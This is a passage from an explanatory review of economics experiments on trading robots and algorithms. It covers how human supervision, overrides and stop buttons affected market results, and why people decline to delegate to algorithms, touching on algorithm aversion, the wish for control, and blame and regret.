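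The order of the rounds weakens the comparison. Manual trading always came first, so people had more experience by the time they could use robots. Some manual rounds at the end, or a group that never received robots, would have shown how much people improved through practice alone.

The starting portfolios changed as well. Under the scoring formula, the share of gains that a market realises is

share = 1 − Σ(final holding − ideal holding)² / Σ(initial holding − ideal holding)².

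People started about 80 units of A away from the ideal in the manual rounds, and between about 102 and 118 units away in the robot rounds. Finishing a given distance from the ideal therefore meant missing a smaller share of the possible gains in the robot rounds. The manual result implies that people finished about 53 units off (as a root-mean-square average). Had they finished just as far off in the robot rounds, they would have realised about 75 per cent of the gains. They actually finished about 43 units off. The robots may well have produced that improvement, but it is smaller than the rise from 55 to 84 per cent suggests. This calculation could understate the improvement, since people who start further away may also miss by more.

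### Weak and strong manual traders

Asparouhova and colleagues divided participants into thirds by their results in the manual rounds and tracked each third's results in the robot rounds. The table shows participants' gains as a percentage of what they would have gained by trading the ideal amount at the price that balances supply and demand.

| Result in manual rounds | Manual rounds | Robot rounds |
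|---|---|---|
| Weakest third | 5% | 74% |
| Middle third | 54% | 81% |
| Strongest third | 108% | 98% |
| Everyone | 55% | 84% |

A person can exceed 100 per cent by trading at better prices than the ones used to calculate it. In the manual rounds, someone who started with no A should have bought 80 units at 1.00, for a gain of 12.8. If she paid an average of 0.95, she gained another 80 × 0.05 = 4.0, which put her at 131 per cent. The extra 4.0 came from the people who sold to her, so the market as a whole still could not exceed 100 per cent. Buying cheaply and reselling at a higher price can also put a person above 100 per cent. Someone who trades at bad enough prices ends up below zero.

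The strongest third's share of all gains fell from 66 per cent in the manual rounds to 39 per cent in the robot rounds, while the weakest third's share rose from 2 to 29 per cent. The strongest third's own result fell from 108 to 98 per cent, but this decline was not statistically significant.

Some of this levelling would have happened without robots. Two rounds are a short test, and people who came last were partly unlucky or still confused, so most would have done better later. For the same reason, those who came first would probably have done worse. This effect cannot explain why the whole group improved, but it makes the robot look more helpful to weak traders than it was. The researchers could have reduced the problem by ranking people on the first manual round and using only the second for the comparison.

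### What manual trading added

Most people still did some trading by hand. Manual orders made up 17 to 60 per cent of trading volume, depending on the round, and the share grew over the session. It is not clear that manual trading helped. People who combined it with a robot did about as well as those who left everything to the robot, once the researchers controlled for how much each person traded. Each unit traded by hand was associated with a result about 0.2 percentage points higher, and each unit traded by the robot with a result 0.3 to 0.6 points higher. People chose whether to trade by hand, so these small differences may reflect who chose to do it.

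The strongest manual traders got better prices in the robot rounds. They paid 4 to 5 cents less per unit than the other groups and sold for over 6 cents more. They relied on robots no less than the other groups, but used takers for 49 per cent of their robot trading, compared with about 30 per cent in the other two groups. Asparouhova and colleagues think well-timed manual trades also contributed to the better prices, but their data cannot separate this effect from that of the takers.

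Takers did well because makers chose narrow spreads. The average spread was 0.17, about a third of the limit, although in theory a maker should set the widest spread available. In the example above, a maker robot with that spread starts by bidding about 1.05 for units worth 0.26 to the seller, so the seller receives most of the early gains.

In a survey at the end of the session, 52 of the 72 participants said it was clear or very clear how the robots chose their trades. Participants who reported a better understanding of the experiment left more of their trading to robots, and those who reported a better understanding of the robots launched them earlier. General enthusiasm for technology mattered less. But participants answered after eight rounds with the robot, so heavy use may have improved their understanding. The researchers did not report whether understanding raised earnings.

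### Choosing between makers and takers

A robot's success depends on which robots other people launch. If everyone picks a taker, nobody posts an offer and no robot trades. Asparouhova and colleagues calculated that best responses lead all the buyers to use makers and all the sellers to use takers, or the reverse. The makers then set wide spreads, and the takers set the narrowest spreads possible.

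With only two traders and no limit on spreads, the maker from the example would choose a spread of 0.88 and start by bidding 0.70. The two would trade about 55 units instead of 110, and the maker would gain twice as much as the taker. As in a prisoner's dilemma, each does the best she can given the other's choice, but together they realise only 75 per cent of the possible gains.

The participants never settled into such a pattern. Slightly more than half of the robots were makers, and both buyers and sellers used a mixture. After each round the researchers told everyone how many makers and takers each side had launched, but this had little effect, and people mostly repeated their own previous choice.

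The failure to coordinate mainly affected prices. When buyers and sellers both have makers, a unit may trade at the high price posted by a buyer's robot or the low price posted by a seller's. Prices within a short interval therefore varied more in the robot rounds than in the manual ones. Allocation suffered less, because a mixed market always contains someone to trade with and because people chose modest spreads. In the example market, robots trading without interruption at the average spreads people chose would miss only 3 or 4 per cent of the possible gains. Most of the 16 per cent that participants failed to realise must have had other causes, such as manual mistakes or people who launched no robot.

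### What the robot's goal leaves to its owner

The robot had no better information than its owner. An on-screen tool showed people what another unit of A was worth to them at any holding, so they could have applied the same rule by hand. But they would have had to recheck it after each trade, about a hundred times per round, while watching the order book. The robot did this without tiring. It also never bought a unit to resell to someone more optimistic, though in a bubble market an owner can instruct her robot to do so.

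The gains also went to the participants, whereas in Corgnet and colleagues' experiment almost all of the increase went to the experimenters' maker robots.

A stop button does little to protect the owner of a robot like this, because the robot never makes a trade that lowers her score. She may still want to withdraw it if it is giving away too much. She contributes by bargaining, which means choosing the spread and the role and accepting good offers by hand.

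The robot avoids losing trades only if its formula is right. The researchers built it from the same equation that they used to pay people, so its goal matched the owner's exactly. An investor outside the laboratory has no such equation, so she has to estimate expected payments and risks, and she may not know how much risk she is willing to bear. If A's expected payment fell from 1.00 to 0.50 and nobody updated the robot, it would value every unit of A 0.50 too highly and keep buying at a loss. A supervisor who could halt the robot would be very useful if she noticed the error. The experiment included no such errors, so it does not show how well people would catch them.

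### Adjusting a robot that can lose

In *Experiments in high-frequency trading*, Aldrich and López Vargas (2020) gave people robots that could lose money and let them change the robots' settings at any moment. They ran 24 markets of six traders each at the University of California, Santa Cruz. The asset had a publicly known value that jumped at random times, and simulated investors arrived at random to buy or sell one unit. After each trade, the software closed the trader's position at the current value, so profits and losses appeared immediately.

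Robots placed the orders, and participants chose whether their robot would be a maker or a sniper, or stay out of the market. A sniper is a taker robot that trades against outdated offers. For example, if a maker offers to sell an asset worth 100.00 at 100.20 and its value jumps to 100.70, a sniper can buy at the old price, gaining 0.50 at the maker's expense. Makers also chose a spread, and anyone could pay a running fee to cut their robot's delay from 0.5 to 0.1 seconds. The shorter delay gives a maker a better chance of withdrawing an outdated offer in time, or a sniper a better chance of reaching it first.

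Half the markets used continuous trading. The others used frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for three seconds and then executes the matching ones at a single price. Speed helps less in a batch auction, because most makers can update their offers before the next auction. Aldrich and López Vargas tested both formats under three market conditions, one calm and two volatile. The table gives the lowest and highest averages across the three conditions.

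| | Continuous trading | Batch auctions |
|---|---|---|
| Traders using makers | 30–54% | 73–79% |
| Traders using snipers | 31–58% | 14–21% |
| Traders paying for speed | 56–69% | 20–32% |
| Narrowest spread on offer | 0.23–0.71 | 0.10–0.18 |
| Changes of role per four-minute period | 17–32 | 6–7 |

People with the same controls thus ran quite different robots depending on the rules of the exchange. Under continuous trading, many paid for speed only to keep up with each other. The fee was wasteful for the group, since everyone already knew the asset's value and faster robots added no new information. Sometimes so many people switched to sniping that nobody was left to serve the investors, and 2.6 per cent of their orders went unfilled, compared with 0.1 per cent in the batch auctions.

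People adjusted constantly but earned little. Average profits ranged from 0.1 to 4.3 units per period under continuous trading and from 0.4 to 1.5 in batch auctions, on a starting balance of 20. If all six traders had kept their spreads wide and not paid for speed, they could have earned between 16 and 40. But any one of them could profit by undercutting the rest, and they undercut each other.

A programming oversight may explain some of the difference in role changes. The batch auction screen showed how many traders were using each role and paying for speed, while the continuous trading screen showed less, which may have made it harder to settle on a role. The researchers consider this minor because people could infer much of the missing information. A larger limitation for judging supervision is that every participant could adjust her robot freely, so, as with the stop button in the bubble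 market, the experiment cannot show whether that freedom was profitable.

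## Overriding an algorithm's decisions one by one

In *Trade-offs in the design of financial algorithms*, Gaudeul and Giannetti (2023) studied overrides with 409 people, most of them students at the University of Pisa. In the summer of 2020, they traded three imaginary stocks on their phones or computers for three weeks. The participants spent one week trading alone and another with an algorithm, then chose how to trade in the third. Some could change any decision the algorithm made, while others had to accept them all. The *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance* published a later version of the paper in 2025 as *Beyond performance*.

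### The disposition effect

Many investors sell stocks that have gained value since they bought them and hold on to stocks that have lost value. Economists call this habit the disposition effect. They disagree about its cause, but one theory is that people want to avoid the regret of selling at a loss.

Liaudinskas (2022) compared human and algorithmic traders on the Copenhagen stock exchange. The humans showed a substantial disposition effect, the tendency to sell winning investments sooner than losing ones, and it was stronger on colder days. Algorithms with a similar trading style showed no significant disposition effect.

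Gaudeul and Giannetti measured the habit with a standard formula:

disposition effect = (gains sold / all gains) − (losses sold / all losses).

Suppose a trader has 20 chances in a week to sell a stock at a gain and takes 6 of them. She also has 20 chances to sell at a loss and takes 4. Her score is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10. Scores range from 1, for someone who sells every winner and keeps every loser, to −1, for someone who does the opposite.

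The disposition effect, the habit of selling winners and keeping losers, is a mistake only in some markets. Selling stocks that have risen makes sense if they tend to fall back, and *When the disposition effect proves to be rational* (2023) presents experimental evidence from professional traders that the effect can be rational. In the Pisa experiment, prices were more likely to continue in the same direction than to reverse, so people with this habit could expect to lose money.

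### A market with a known best strategy

Each stock was in either a good or a bad state, and traders could not see which. In the good state, its price had a 70 per cent chance of rising and a 30 per cent chance of falling. In the bad state, these odds were reversed. Each change was equally likely to be 5, 10 or 15 units of experimental money. Between price changes, the stock had a 20 per cent chance of switching state.

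Participants knew all these odds, so in principle they could work out how likely a stock was to be in its good state. Call this probability *q*. Before the next price change, the possible switch alters it to

*r* = 0.8 × *q* + 0.2 × (1 − *q*).

If the price then rises, the new probability is

0.7 × *r* / (0.7 × *r* + 0.3 × (1 − *r*)),

and if it falls, 0.7 and 0.3 change places.

A stock starts with *q* at 50 per cent, so *r* is also 50 per cent, and a rise lifts *q* to 70 per cent. Before the next change, *r* is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 62 per cent. If the price now falls, *q* drops to 0.186 / 0.452, or about 41 per cent. The best strategy is to own a stock when *q* is above 50 per cent and not when it is below, so a trader who holds this stock should sell.

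In practice this nearly always means keeping a stock that has just risen and selling one that has just fallen, except after a long run in one direction. If a stock has risen four times in a row, one fall still leaves the probability at 50.7 per cent, which is just enough to justify keeping it.

There were three eight-hour trading rounds a day, and an email reminded participants of each new one. They began each week with one share of each stock, worth 100 units apiece, and 50 units in cash, for a total worth 14 euros. Nobody could own more than one share of a stock, so in each round participants only had to decide whether to own each of the three stocks. The researchers paid everyone for one of the three weeks, picked at random. The average payment was 17.80 euros, including 5 euros for taking part.

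### Two algorithms, each locked or overridable

One algorithm calculated the probabilities and bought or sold accordingly, while the other blocked trading. Blocking can be useful because it stops people from selling winners and keeping losers. The researchers also thought that people who disliked the trading algorithm's choices might accept an algorithm that made no trades.

Each of the two algorithms came in a locked version and a version that participants could override. Participants read a one-sentence description of their algorithm's rule but did not see the probabilities on the screen. Both algorithms acted only in every second round. Participants traded by hand in the other rounds, so even those with a locked algorithm made half of the decisions themselves.

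In the first week, 197 people had an algorithm and 212 traded alone, and in the second week they swapped. The first week gives the cleanest comparison between the groups because nobody had any practice yet.

Gaudeul and Giannetti scored each decision +1 if it agreed with the best strategy and −1 if it went against it, then averaged the scores. Following the strategy perfectly gives an average of 1, while never trading gives about 0 because doing nothing is right about half the time. The score does not depend on prices after the decision.

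### What overriding cost

The table shows the results for the first week.

| | No algorithm | Locked trading | Overridable trading | Locked blocking | Overridable blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 212 | 45 | 53 | 48 | 51 |
| Optimality score | 0.019 | 0.554 | 0.320 | 0.132 | 0.166 |
| Disposition effect | 0.088 | −0.321 | −0.129 | −0.012 | −0.021 |
| Stocks traded per round | 0.48 | 1.14 | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
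| Share of decisions that people overrode | – | – | 21.9% | – | 12.0% |

People who traded alone did about as well as if they had tossed a coin for each decision. The locked trading algorithm raised the score by 0.535 and the overridable one by 0.301, so letting people override the algorithm removed about 44 per cent of the gain. The estimated loss of 0.234 is not very precise because the groups are small, and the paper's standard errors imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.13 to 0.34. People with the overridable algorithm still did clearly better than people with no algorithm.

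The overrides account for almost the entire loss. Each one turned a score of +1 into −1, a loss of 2 points. People overrode 21.9 per cent of the algorithm's decisions, and it acted in half the rounds, so the expected loss is 2 × 0.219 × 0.5 = 0.219. This is close to the actual loss of 0.234, so there is little sign that the override button also made people trade worse in the rounds they handled themselves.

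The disposition effects above differ from those in the 2023 paper's table, which appears to contain an error. The table gives −0.409 for the locked trading algorithm and −0.217 for the overridable one, but the same numbers appear in the paper's regression as differences from people without an algorithm. Adding that group's 0.088 gives the levels shown here. The paper's average for all four algorithm groups, −0.116, also matches the corrected figures and not the printed ones.

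Permission to override may do less harm once people have some experience. *Fostering the adoption of robo advisors* (Gaudeul and Giannetti, 2021), an earlier version of the study, also reports results for people who traded alone in the first week and received the algorithm in the second. The locked trading algorithm reduced their disposition effect by 0.48 from one week to the next, and the overridable one reduced it by 0.38, about a fifth less. Among people who started with the algorithm, the reduction in the 2021 figures was 44 per cent smaller when they could override it, the same loss as for the optimality score. A week of trading alone may have taught people how hard the task was, but the groups had only about 50 members each, so the difference could be due to chance.

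The evidence that blocking helps is mixed. In the first week, people with the locked blocking algorithm scored 0.132, well above the 0.019 of people trading alone. Since the blocked rounds should contribute a score close to zero, these people must have scored about 0.26 in the rounds when they could trade. Perhaps they chose more carefully because they knew they would be stuck with the result for another round. But in the 2021 version, people who received the same algorithm in the second week showed no such improvement. Their disposition effect was 0.146 when they traded alone and 0.145 with the algorithm. These figures seem to leave out the blocked rounds.

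It is also unclear whether people learned from the algorithms. In the 2021 analysis, those who started with an algorithm showed less of the disposition effect when they later traded alone than others had shown in their first week. The difference could come from learning from the algorithm or from a week's practice. Gaudeul and Giannetti acknowledge that they cannot tell which, because no group traded alone for two weeks.

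### Why people overrode the better algorithm more

Participants overrode 21.9 per cent of the trading algorithm's decisions and 12.0 per cent of the blocking algorithm's. They would have earned the most by leaving the trading algorithm alone and overriding the blocking one often.

This pattern may reflect a preferred amount of trading rather than greater trust in the worse algorithm. People traded 0.48 stocks per round without an algorithm, compared with 1.14 under the locked trading algorithm and 0.33 under the locked blocking algorithm. When people could override either algorithm, they moved back towards their usual level. They had more to undo with the trading algorithm because it departed further from that level.

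The reported activity figures conflict, so they need some caution. The papers also report that participants bought or sold at least one stock in 57 to 74 per cent of rounds, which is impossible if they traded an average of only 0.48 stocks per round. The higher figures may count every round in which someone submitted a decision. The comparison between groups should still hold, since the researchers counted trades the same way in each.

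Overrides were also unevenly spread among participants. According to the 2021 version, 26 per cent of all participants pressed the override button at least once in the first two weeks. Only about half had the button, so roughly half of those who could override an algorithm did not do so in that time. The others must have overridden theirs much more often than the averages suggest. A warning or a limit on the number of overrides might therefore prevent much of the loss without affecting most users, although the experiment tested neither.

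People had little chance of discovering that their overrides were a mistake, because doing the opposite of the best strategy still turns out well 45.2 per cent of the time in this market. Someone who overrode the algorithm ten times would typically see four or five of those decisions succeed, and might well conclude that she was good at judging the market.

### Who kept the algorithm

Before the third week, participants chose whether to trade alone or with the algorithm they had tried. Only 36.7 per cent chose the algorithm, although it would have improved almost anyone's decisions. The table shows the share in each group.

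| | Locked blocking | Overridable blocking | Locked trading | Overridable trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm in week 1 | 38% | 43% | 38% | 38% |
| Algorithm in week 2 | 19% | 32% | 41% | 50% |
| Everyone | 27% | 37% | 40% | 43% |

The type of algorithm mattered mainly to people who had just used it. Among them, 45 per cent with the trading algorithm kept it, compared with 25 per cent with the blocking one. The researchers had expected the reverse because they thought people would object less to an algorithm that did nothing. Among people who had used the algorithm a week earlier, this difference had largely disappeared.

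The evidence that an override button makes people more willing to use an algorithm is weaker. Overall, 83 of the 207 people who could override the algorithm kept it (40 per cent), compared with 67 of the 202 who could not (33 per cent). If the button had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in seven, and the 2021 version reports it as not significant. The 2023 paper reports a significant gap of about 10 percentage points among people who had just used the algorithm. However, its standard error for that gap is only 2 points, while a simple comparison of the two percentages gives 6.5, which would make this gap not significant either.

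Gaudeul and Giannetti recommend letting people override the algorithm, arguing that this increases adoption and still leaves them better off. By their own figures, however, the increase in adoption appears too small to make up for the gains lost through overrides. If 39.6 per cent of people adopt the locked trading algorithm and each gains 0.535, the average gain per person offered it is 0.21. If 43.4 per cent adopt the overridable version and each gains 0.301, the average is 0.13. About 70 per cent would have to adopt the overridable version for its average gain to match that of the locked one.

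This calculation assumes that people who choose an algorithm gain as much from it as people who had no choice. The answer also changes if experience makes overriding less harmful. For people who traded alone first, the average reductions in the disposition effect are nearly equal: 0.412 × 0.48 = 0.20 for the locked algorithm and 0.50 × 0.38 = 0.19 for the overridable one. An override button may therefore be a reasonable concession to experienced users, but the experiment gives no strong reason to think it raises the overall benefit.

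In a closing questionnaire, 48 per cent of adopters said they chose the algorithm mainly because it improved their performance. Others valued having their mind (17 per cent) or their time (14 per cent) free for other things. Among people who turned it down, 40 per cent said they liked to keep control, a quarter thought the algorithm made their results worse, and 18 per cent enjoyed trading. Other experiments have studied the desire for control more directly.

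The wish for control cannot fully explain the refusals. People offered an overridable algorithm could have changed any decision they disliked, yet 60 per cent of them still turned it down. Some may have preferred to make the decisions themselves from the start instead of correcting an algorithm's. An algorithm also takes away part of the fun for people who enjoy trading.

Traders also gave up little money by refusing the algorithm. A trader who followed the best strategy in every round could expect to earn about 30 units (1.20 euros) more in a week than one who kept all three stocks. Only one week in three counted for pay, so even a perfect algorithm would have added about 40 cents on average in the third week, and the one on offer acted in only half the rounds. Investors with their savings at stake might choose differently.

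### How luck misleads

The best strategy is right only 54.8 per cent of the time. To see why, suppose that a stock is in its good state. There is a 70 per cent chance that its price rises, in which case the trader keeps it. The chance of another rise is then 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62 per cent. There is a 30 per cent chance that the price falls instead, in which case she sells, and the chance of another fall is 38 per cent. Her decision therefore turns out well with a probability of

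0.70 × 0.62 + 0.30 × 0.38 = 54.8 per cent.

The result is the same for a stock in its bad state. Doing nothing is right 50 per cent of the time, so the best possible algorithm makes only about five more correct decisions per hundred than one that never trades.

A week is far too short to notice such a small advantage. The algorithm made roughly 30 decisions in that time, and in about a quarter of weeks fewer than half of them would turn out well. Someone who decided by tossing a coin would have a better success rate than the algorithm in about a third of weeks. A participant would need to watch more than 400 decisions, or about 14 weeks of trading, to distinguish a success rate of 54.8 per cent from 50 per cent with reasonable confidence.

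Participants nonetheless seem to have judged by results. The researchers calculated how often each person's decisions turned out well in the week they worked alone, and how often the algorithm's decisions did in the other week. They then divided participants into quarters on each measure.

| | Lowest quarter | Second | Third | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own success rate | 43% | 50% | 53% | 59% |
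| Share who adopted the algorithm | 46% | 36% | 28% | 31% |
| Algorithm's success rate | 42% | 50% | 57% | 66% |
| Share who adopted the algorithm | 25% | 37% | 45% | 41% |

The trading algorithm followed the same strategy for everyone, so differences in its success came from luck. People's own success rates also reflected skill, but only slightly. The quarter of participants with the best decisions succeeded 54 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the quarter with the worst. In a regression that controlled for people's trading habits, a rise of 10 percentage points in the algorithm's success rate was associated with a rise of 7 or 8 points in adoption. The same rise in a person's own success rate was associated with a fall of 7 to 10 points, but the fall was statistically significant only for people who had just traded alone.

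People with a weaker disposition effect traded more skilfully and needed help less, but they adopted an algorithm slightly more often, at about 40 per cent compared with 32 per cent, perhaps because its decisions resembled their own. The most likely adopters were therefore people who had traded sensibly but been unlucky.

The 2021 version reached a different conclusion about results, finding that the 68 per cent of participants who earned more in the week with the algorithm were no more likely to adopt it. Gaudeul and Giannetti wrote then that participants had disregarded the comparison. The two versions' findings could both be true if people remember whether particular trades worked out but do not compare weekly totals. Earnings also depended on whether prices happened to rise that week, which had nothing to do with the algorithm. Still, the importance of luck is less certain than the 2023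 paper suggests, because it depends on how the researchers measure success. The later reading has prevailed, and Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2026), in *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets*, describe it as the main finding of the published version.

Gaudeul and Giannetti also drew only six series of prices in advance and used them for all 409 participants. This makes groups easier to compare, but many people saw the same stocks rise and fall at the same time, so the experiment provides much less evidence about the effects of chance price movements than 409 separate price histories would.

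### An algorithm that was right by design

The experiment's most important limit is that nobody could expect to improve on the trading algorithm's decisions. The algorithm used the exact odds that generated the prices, and participants had no information that it lacked. The experiment could therefore show the losses from overriding but hardly any benefits. The 44 per cent loss measures what people give up when they interfere with an algorithm that is already as good as possible.

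Real algorithms can be wrong about the market. If stocks in the experiment had switched state 80 per cent of the time instead of 20, a rise would have made a fall more likely. The algorithm, if nobody had updated it, would have been right only 45.2 per cent of the time. A supervisor who noticed the pattern and reversed every decision would have been right 54.8 per cent of the time.

Supervisors may also know something that the algorithm does not. The algorithm sells the stock whose probability of being in its good state has dropped to 41 per cent. A supervisor with reliable inside knowledge that the stock is in its good state would put the chance of a rise at 62 per cent, and would be right to keep it.

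When a supervisor and an algorithm disagree on a single decision about whether to own a stock, one of them turns out to be right. Overriding the algorithm therefore improves returns if the supervisor is right in more than half of the cases where she intervenes, at least when the price changes are of similar size. Even a supervisor who is usually worse than the algorithm could add value if she intervened only when she had good reason to. Participants in the Pisa experiment could not do this with the trading algorithm, because they never had such a reason.

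Other studies, including *For Better or For Worse*, have the same problem. Lambrecht and colleagues ran a ten-week experiment in which an algorithm that people could override outperformed one that only gave advice. They also note that the experiment was designed so that following the algorithm was optimal. A fairer test of human judgement would use an algorithm that sometimes makes errors, or give some participants useful private information. Researchers could then count both the errors people corrected and the good decisions they spoiled.

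The blocking algorithm comes closest to such a test, because doing nothing was often wrong and people could improve on it. They overrode 12.0 per cent of its decisions. If every override had been correct, the score would have risen by 2 × 0.12 × 0.5 = 0.12, but it rose by 0.034, from 0.132 to 0.166. With about 50 people in each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly −0.07 to 0.14, so the data are consistent both with almost perfect overriding and with overriding that made the results slightly worse.

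## Why people want to keep control of an algorithm

Most participants in Gaudeul and Giannetti's Pisa experiment turned down an algorithm that would have improved their decisions, even when they could override it. Common explanations for such refusals are that people distrust algorithms, want to make their own decisions no matter who or what would replace them, or worry about blame and regret if something goes wrong. The reason matters because better information about an algorithm's record could reduce distrust but would do little to persuade a supervisor who simply likes making the decisions.

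### What each explanation predicts

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey introduced the term "algorithm aversion" for distrust of algorithms in 2015, after experiments in which people who had seen a forecasting algorithm make mistakes often preferred a less accurate human. If this distrust explains why people refuse to give up control, they should delegate less to an algorithm than to an equally good person, and lose faith in the algorithm faster after an error. Some studies instead find that people prefer algorithms to other people, which is known as algorithm appreciation.

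If someone wants to decide for herself, she should refuse a human expert as readily as an algorithm. If she can only choose between an algorithm and another person, she should have no special objection to the algorithm, because she gives up the decision either way.

Blame and regret could give a person reasons both to hand a decision to an algorithm and to keep it. A loss may hurt more when she has only herself to blame, but she may also regret having followed an algorithm against her own judgement.

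A low rate of delegation is, by itself, weak evidence that people distrust algorithms. If 40 per cent of people let an algorithm decide for them, the other 60 per cent may distrust it, but perhaps only 20 per cent would have let a human expert decide.

### Choosing between an agent and oneself

In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) ran two laboratory experiments with paid participants, one on hiring and one on forecasting. They asked each participant how willing she was to delegate to an AI agent and, separately, to a human one. Participants delegated too little to both, even when they knew that the agents performed better, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human.

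The preference for the AI contradicts algorithm aversion, at least in these tasks. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf suggest that people have a general preference for making their own decisions. But overconfidence could produce the same pattern. A participant who overestimates her own performance will keep her decisions whichever agent she is offered, though she would gladly delegate them to one she believed was better than her.

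Other experiments avoid this problem by studying choices that bring no practical benefit. In *Choosing (not) to choose*, Freundt, Herz and Kopp found that a majority of people still valued choosing for themselves, while a substantial minority preferred not to. In *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice of Autonomy*, Freundt and Herz (2025) found the same preference in nine countries, although its strength varied greatly. It was stronger among people who highly valued self-reliance and personal identity. So the wish to decide does not depend on overconfidence, but these results do not show how much of people's reluctance to use a trading algorithm comes from that wish.

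In *Delegation Decisions in Finance* (Holzmeister, Holmén and colleagues, 2020), 550 working adults in Sweden took the role of clients. Each made 25 decisions about how to divide 100 kronor (about 11 US dollars) among two or five assets, whose returns depended on a coin toss. In one decision, each krona in asset A paid 1.20 if the coin landed tails, and each krona in asset B paid 3.60 if it landed heads. Someone who put 80 kronor in A and 20 in B would receive either 96 or 72, an average of 84. Putting 75 in A and 25 in B would have guaranteed 90.

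After the last decision, the researchers offered to replace all of a client's choices with those of an agent, which they had picked at random from three types: an algorithm, a finance professional who earned the same amount as the client, and a finance professional who earned a fixed 200 kronor. A client who accepted chose a risk level from 1 to 4 and stated the most she would pay for the agent, up to 50 kronor. In the example above, the algorithm would have chosen the 75–25 split at the lowest risk level.

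| Agent on offer | Clients | Share who delegated | Average amount delegators would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 182 | 37.9% | 34.8 kronor |
| Professional earning the same as the client | 185 | 25.9% | 33.3 kronor |
| Professional with a fixed fee | 183 | 16.9% | 31.3 kronor |

Only the differences in delegation, not those in the amounts, are statistically significant. Clients clearly preferred the algorithm, but the experiment did not compare a person and a machine on equal terms. The instructions described the algorithm as maximising the client's expected profit at her chosen level of risk, whereas a professional might have been careless or unskilled. Clients also delegated more to professionals who shared their payoff, so the algorithm may have appealed to them partly because it had no interests of its own.

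Even so, 62 per cent of the clients who could use the algorithm kept their own decisions. The price does not explain this, because they could have offered a very small amount. The timing might explain it, because clients had already spent about 20 minutes on the task, so delegating saved them no effort and meant throwing away their own work. The experiment may also have missed some of the people keenest to delegate. Fewer than 7 per cent of those invited completed it, and people who dislike dealing with money may have ignored the invitation.

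Holzmeister and colleagues found no clear relationship between overconfidence and delegation, but they measured overconfidence with a numeracy test, and people may be overconfident about investing without being overconfident about arithmetic. Clients who had made better decisions were less likely to use the algorithm, which is reasonable because they had less to gain from it.

Trust was a stronger predictor of delegation. Clients whose trust in robo-advisors was one standard deviation higher were about 17 percentage points more likely to delegate to the algorithm. Clients whose trust in finance professionals was one standard deviation higher were about 12 points more likely to delegate to a professional who shared their payoff, and 7 points more likely to delegate to one who earned a fixed fee. But clients answered the trust questions after deciding whether to delegate, so some may have given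 answers that fitted their decision. The results are also consistent with a broad distrust of any person or algorithm that would take over.

People may well have both motives. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 US adults. Those who trusted an AI agent more wanted it to do more for them, and those who thought automation would make a task less fulfilling wanted it to do less. Many were happy for the agent to do most of the work as long as they stayed involved or had the final say.

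### When someone else decides either way

A laboratory experiment at the University of Mannheim, with 114 participants in 12 sessions, did not let investors decide for themselves. In each session, the person who scored best on a test of financial knowledge and numeracy became the fund manager, and the others chose whether to invest with this person or with an algorithm. They made this choice before each of ten blocks of six investment decisions.

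In each decision, the manager and the algorithm separately picked either a bond that paid 3 euros or a stock that paid 5 or 1. As in Pisa, the stock had a 70 per cent chance of paying 5 euros if it was in a good state and a 30 per cent chance if it was in a bad one, and the algorithm calculated which state was more likely. Unlike in Pisa, the state stayed the same for the whole block. After a single payment of 5 euros, for example, the stock's expected next payment was 3.32 euros, so the algorithm picked it over the bond.

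When the algorithm and the human managers charged the same fee, 56 per cent of investors initially chose the algorithm (95 per cent confidence interval 46 to 66). The share fell to 44 per cent around the middle of the experiment and rose to 63 per cent by the end. When either option cost 1 euro more than the other, only about one investor in seven chose it at the start. Few people seem to have had a strong preference for either. They were right not to pay an extra euro for the algorithm, since it earned only 0.58 euros more per block than the human managers.

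The experiment should have detected strong algorithm aversion, although it could have missed a difference of less than about 10 percentage points. In Mannheim, 56 per cent of investors chose the algorithm, compared with 38 per cent who delegated to the algorithm in Sweden, as one would expect if people mainly want to decide for themselves. But the Mannheim investors were students with a different task, and people who pick at random between two agents will choose the algorithm half the time.

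Algorithm aversion appears in some settings. Bizer and Filiz (2024), in *Casting out the devil with beelzebub*, found that people became less willing to choose an algorithm over a less successful human expert when they could lose money. This matters for trading, where losses are common. The American Marketing Association's *When consumers prefer human advice over AI and what policymakers should know* reports that people generally prefer human advice when making decisions for themselves. But Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, ran two experiments with 5,639 participants and found that people delegated a moral decision more often to an AI than to another person.

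### Blame and regret

People who tend to blame others seem more willing to give up control. Holzmeister and colleagues asked clients whether they sometimes blamed someone who happened to be nearby after accidentally hurting themselves, and whether they could resist the temptation to blame others for accidents. Across all three types of agent, clients who scored one standard deviation higher on these questions were 4.5 percentage points more likely to delegate.

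The data do not show that an algorithm is less useful as a scapegoat than a person. The estimated effect was 5.3 points for the algorithm and 5.7 for the professional with a fixed fee, though only the second is statistically significant by itself.

Blaming someone else can also make a loss easier to accept. Holzmeister and colleagues cite earlier research in which delegation reversed the disposition effect, because investors found it easier to sell a losing investment when they could blame a manager.

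Filiz (2022), in *Algorithm Aversion as an obstacle in the establishment of robo advisors*, found that participants tried harder and did better when they invested for others, but were no more willing to use a robo-advisor. They consulted it in only about 40 per cent of cases. If people kept control because they feared blame, one might expect their willingness to use the robo-advisor to change when the money was someone else's.

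Kovalchuk (2026), in *Who Leads the Trade?*, measured how people felt about the results of their trades. In a trading simulator, 88 people each completed 15 paid trials with an algorithm, for a total of 1,320. They took a lot of responsibility for gains and much less for losses, and they thought the algorithm had influenced them more when a trade had gone badly. People may therefore like an algorithm they are free to ignore because they can take the credit for gains and blame the algorithm for losses.

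Being able to decide for themselves also reduced participants' distress after losses, and those who chose to ignore the algorithm felt less regret. These results don't justify Kovalchuk's conclusion that trading software should avoid full automation, because people who ignore an algorithm may be less prone to regret in the first place. This is plausible because regret after losses depended strongly on the person in the study. Lower regret also doesn't mean better trading. The Pisa participants who overrode the trading algorithm may have felt fine about it, but they made worse decisions.

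The experiment measured regret after the trade, so it does not show that people keep control because they expect to feel less of it.

### Handing over control and taking it back

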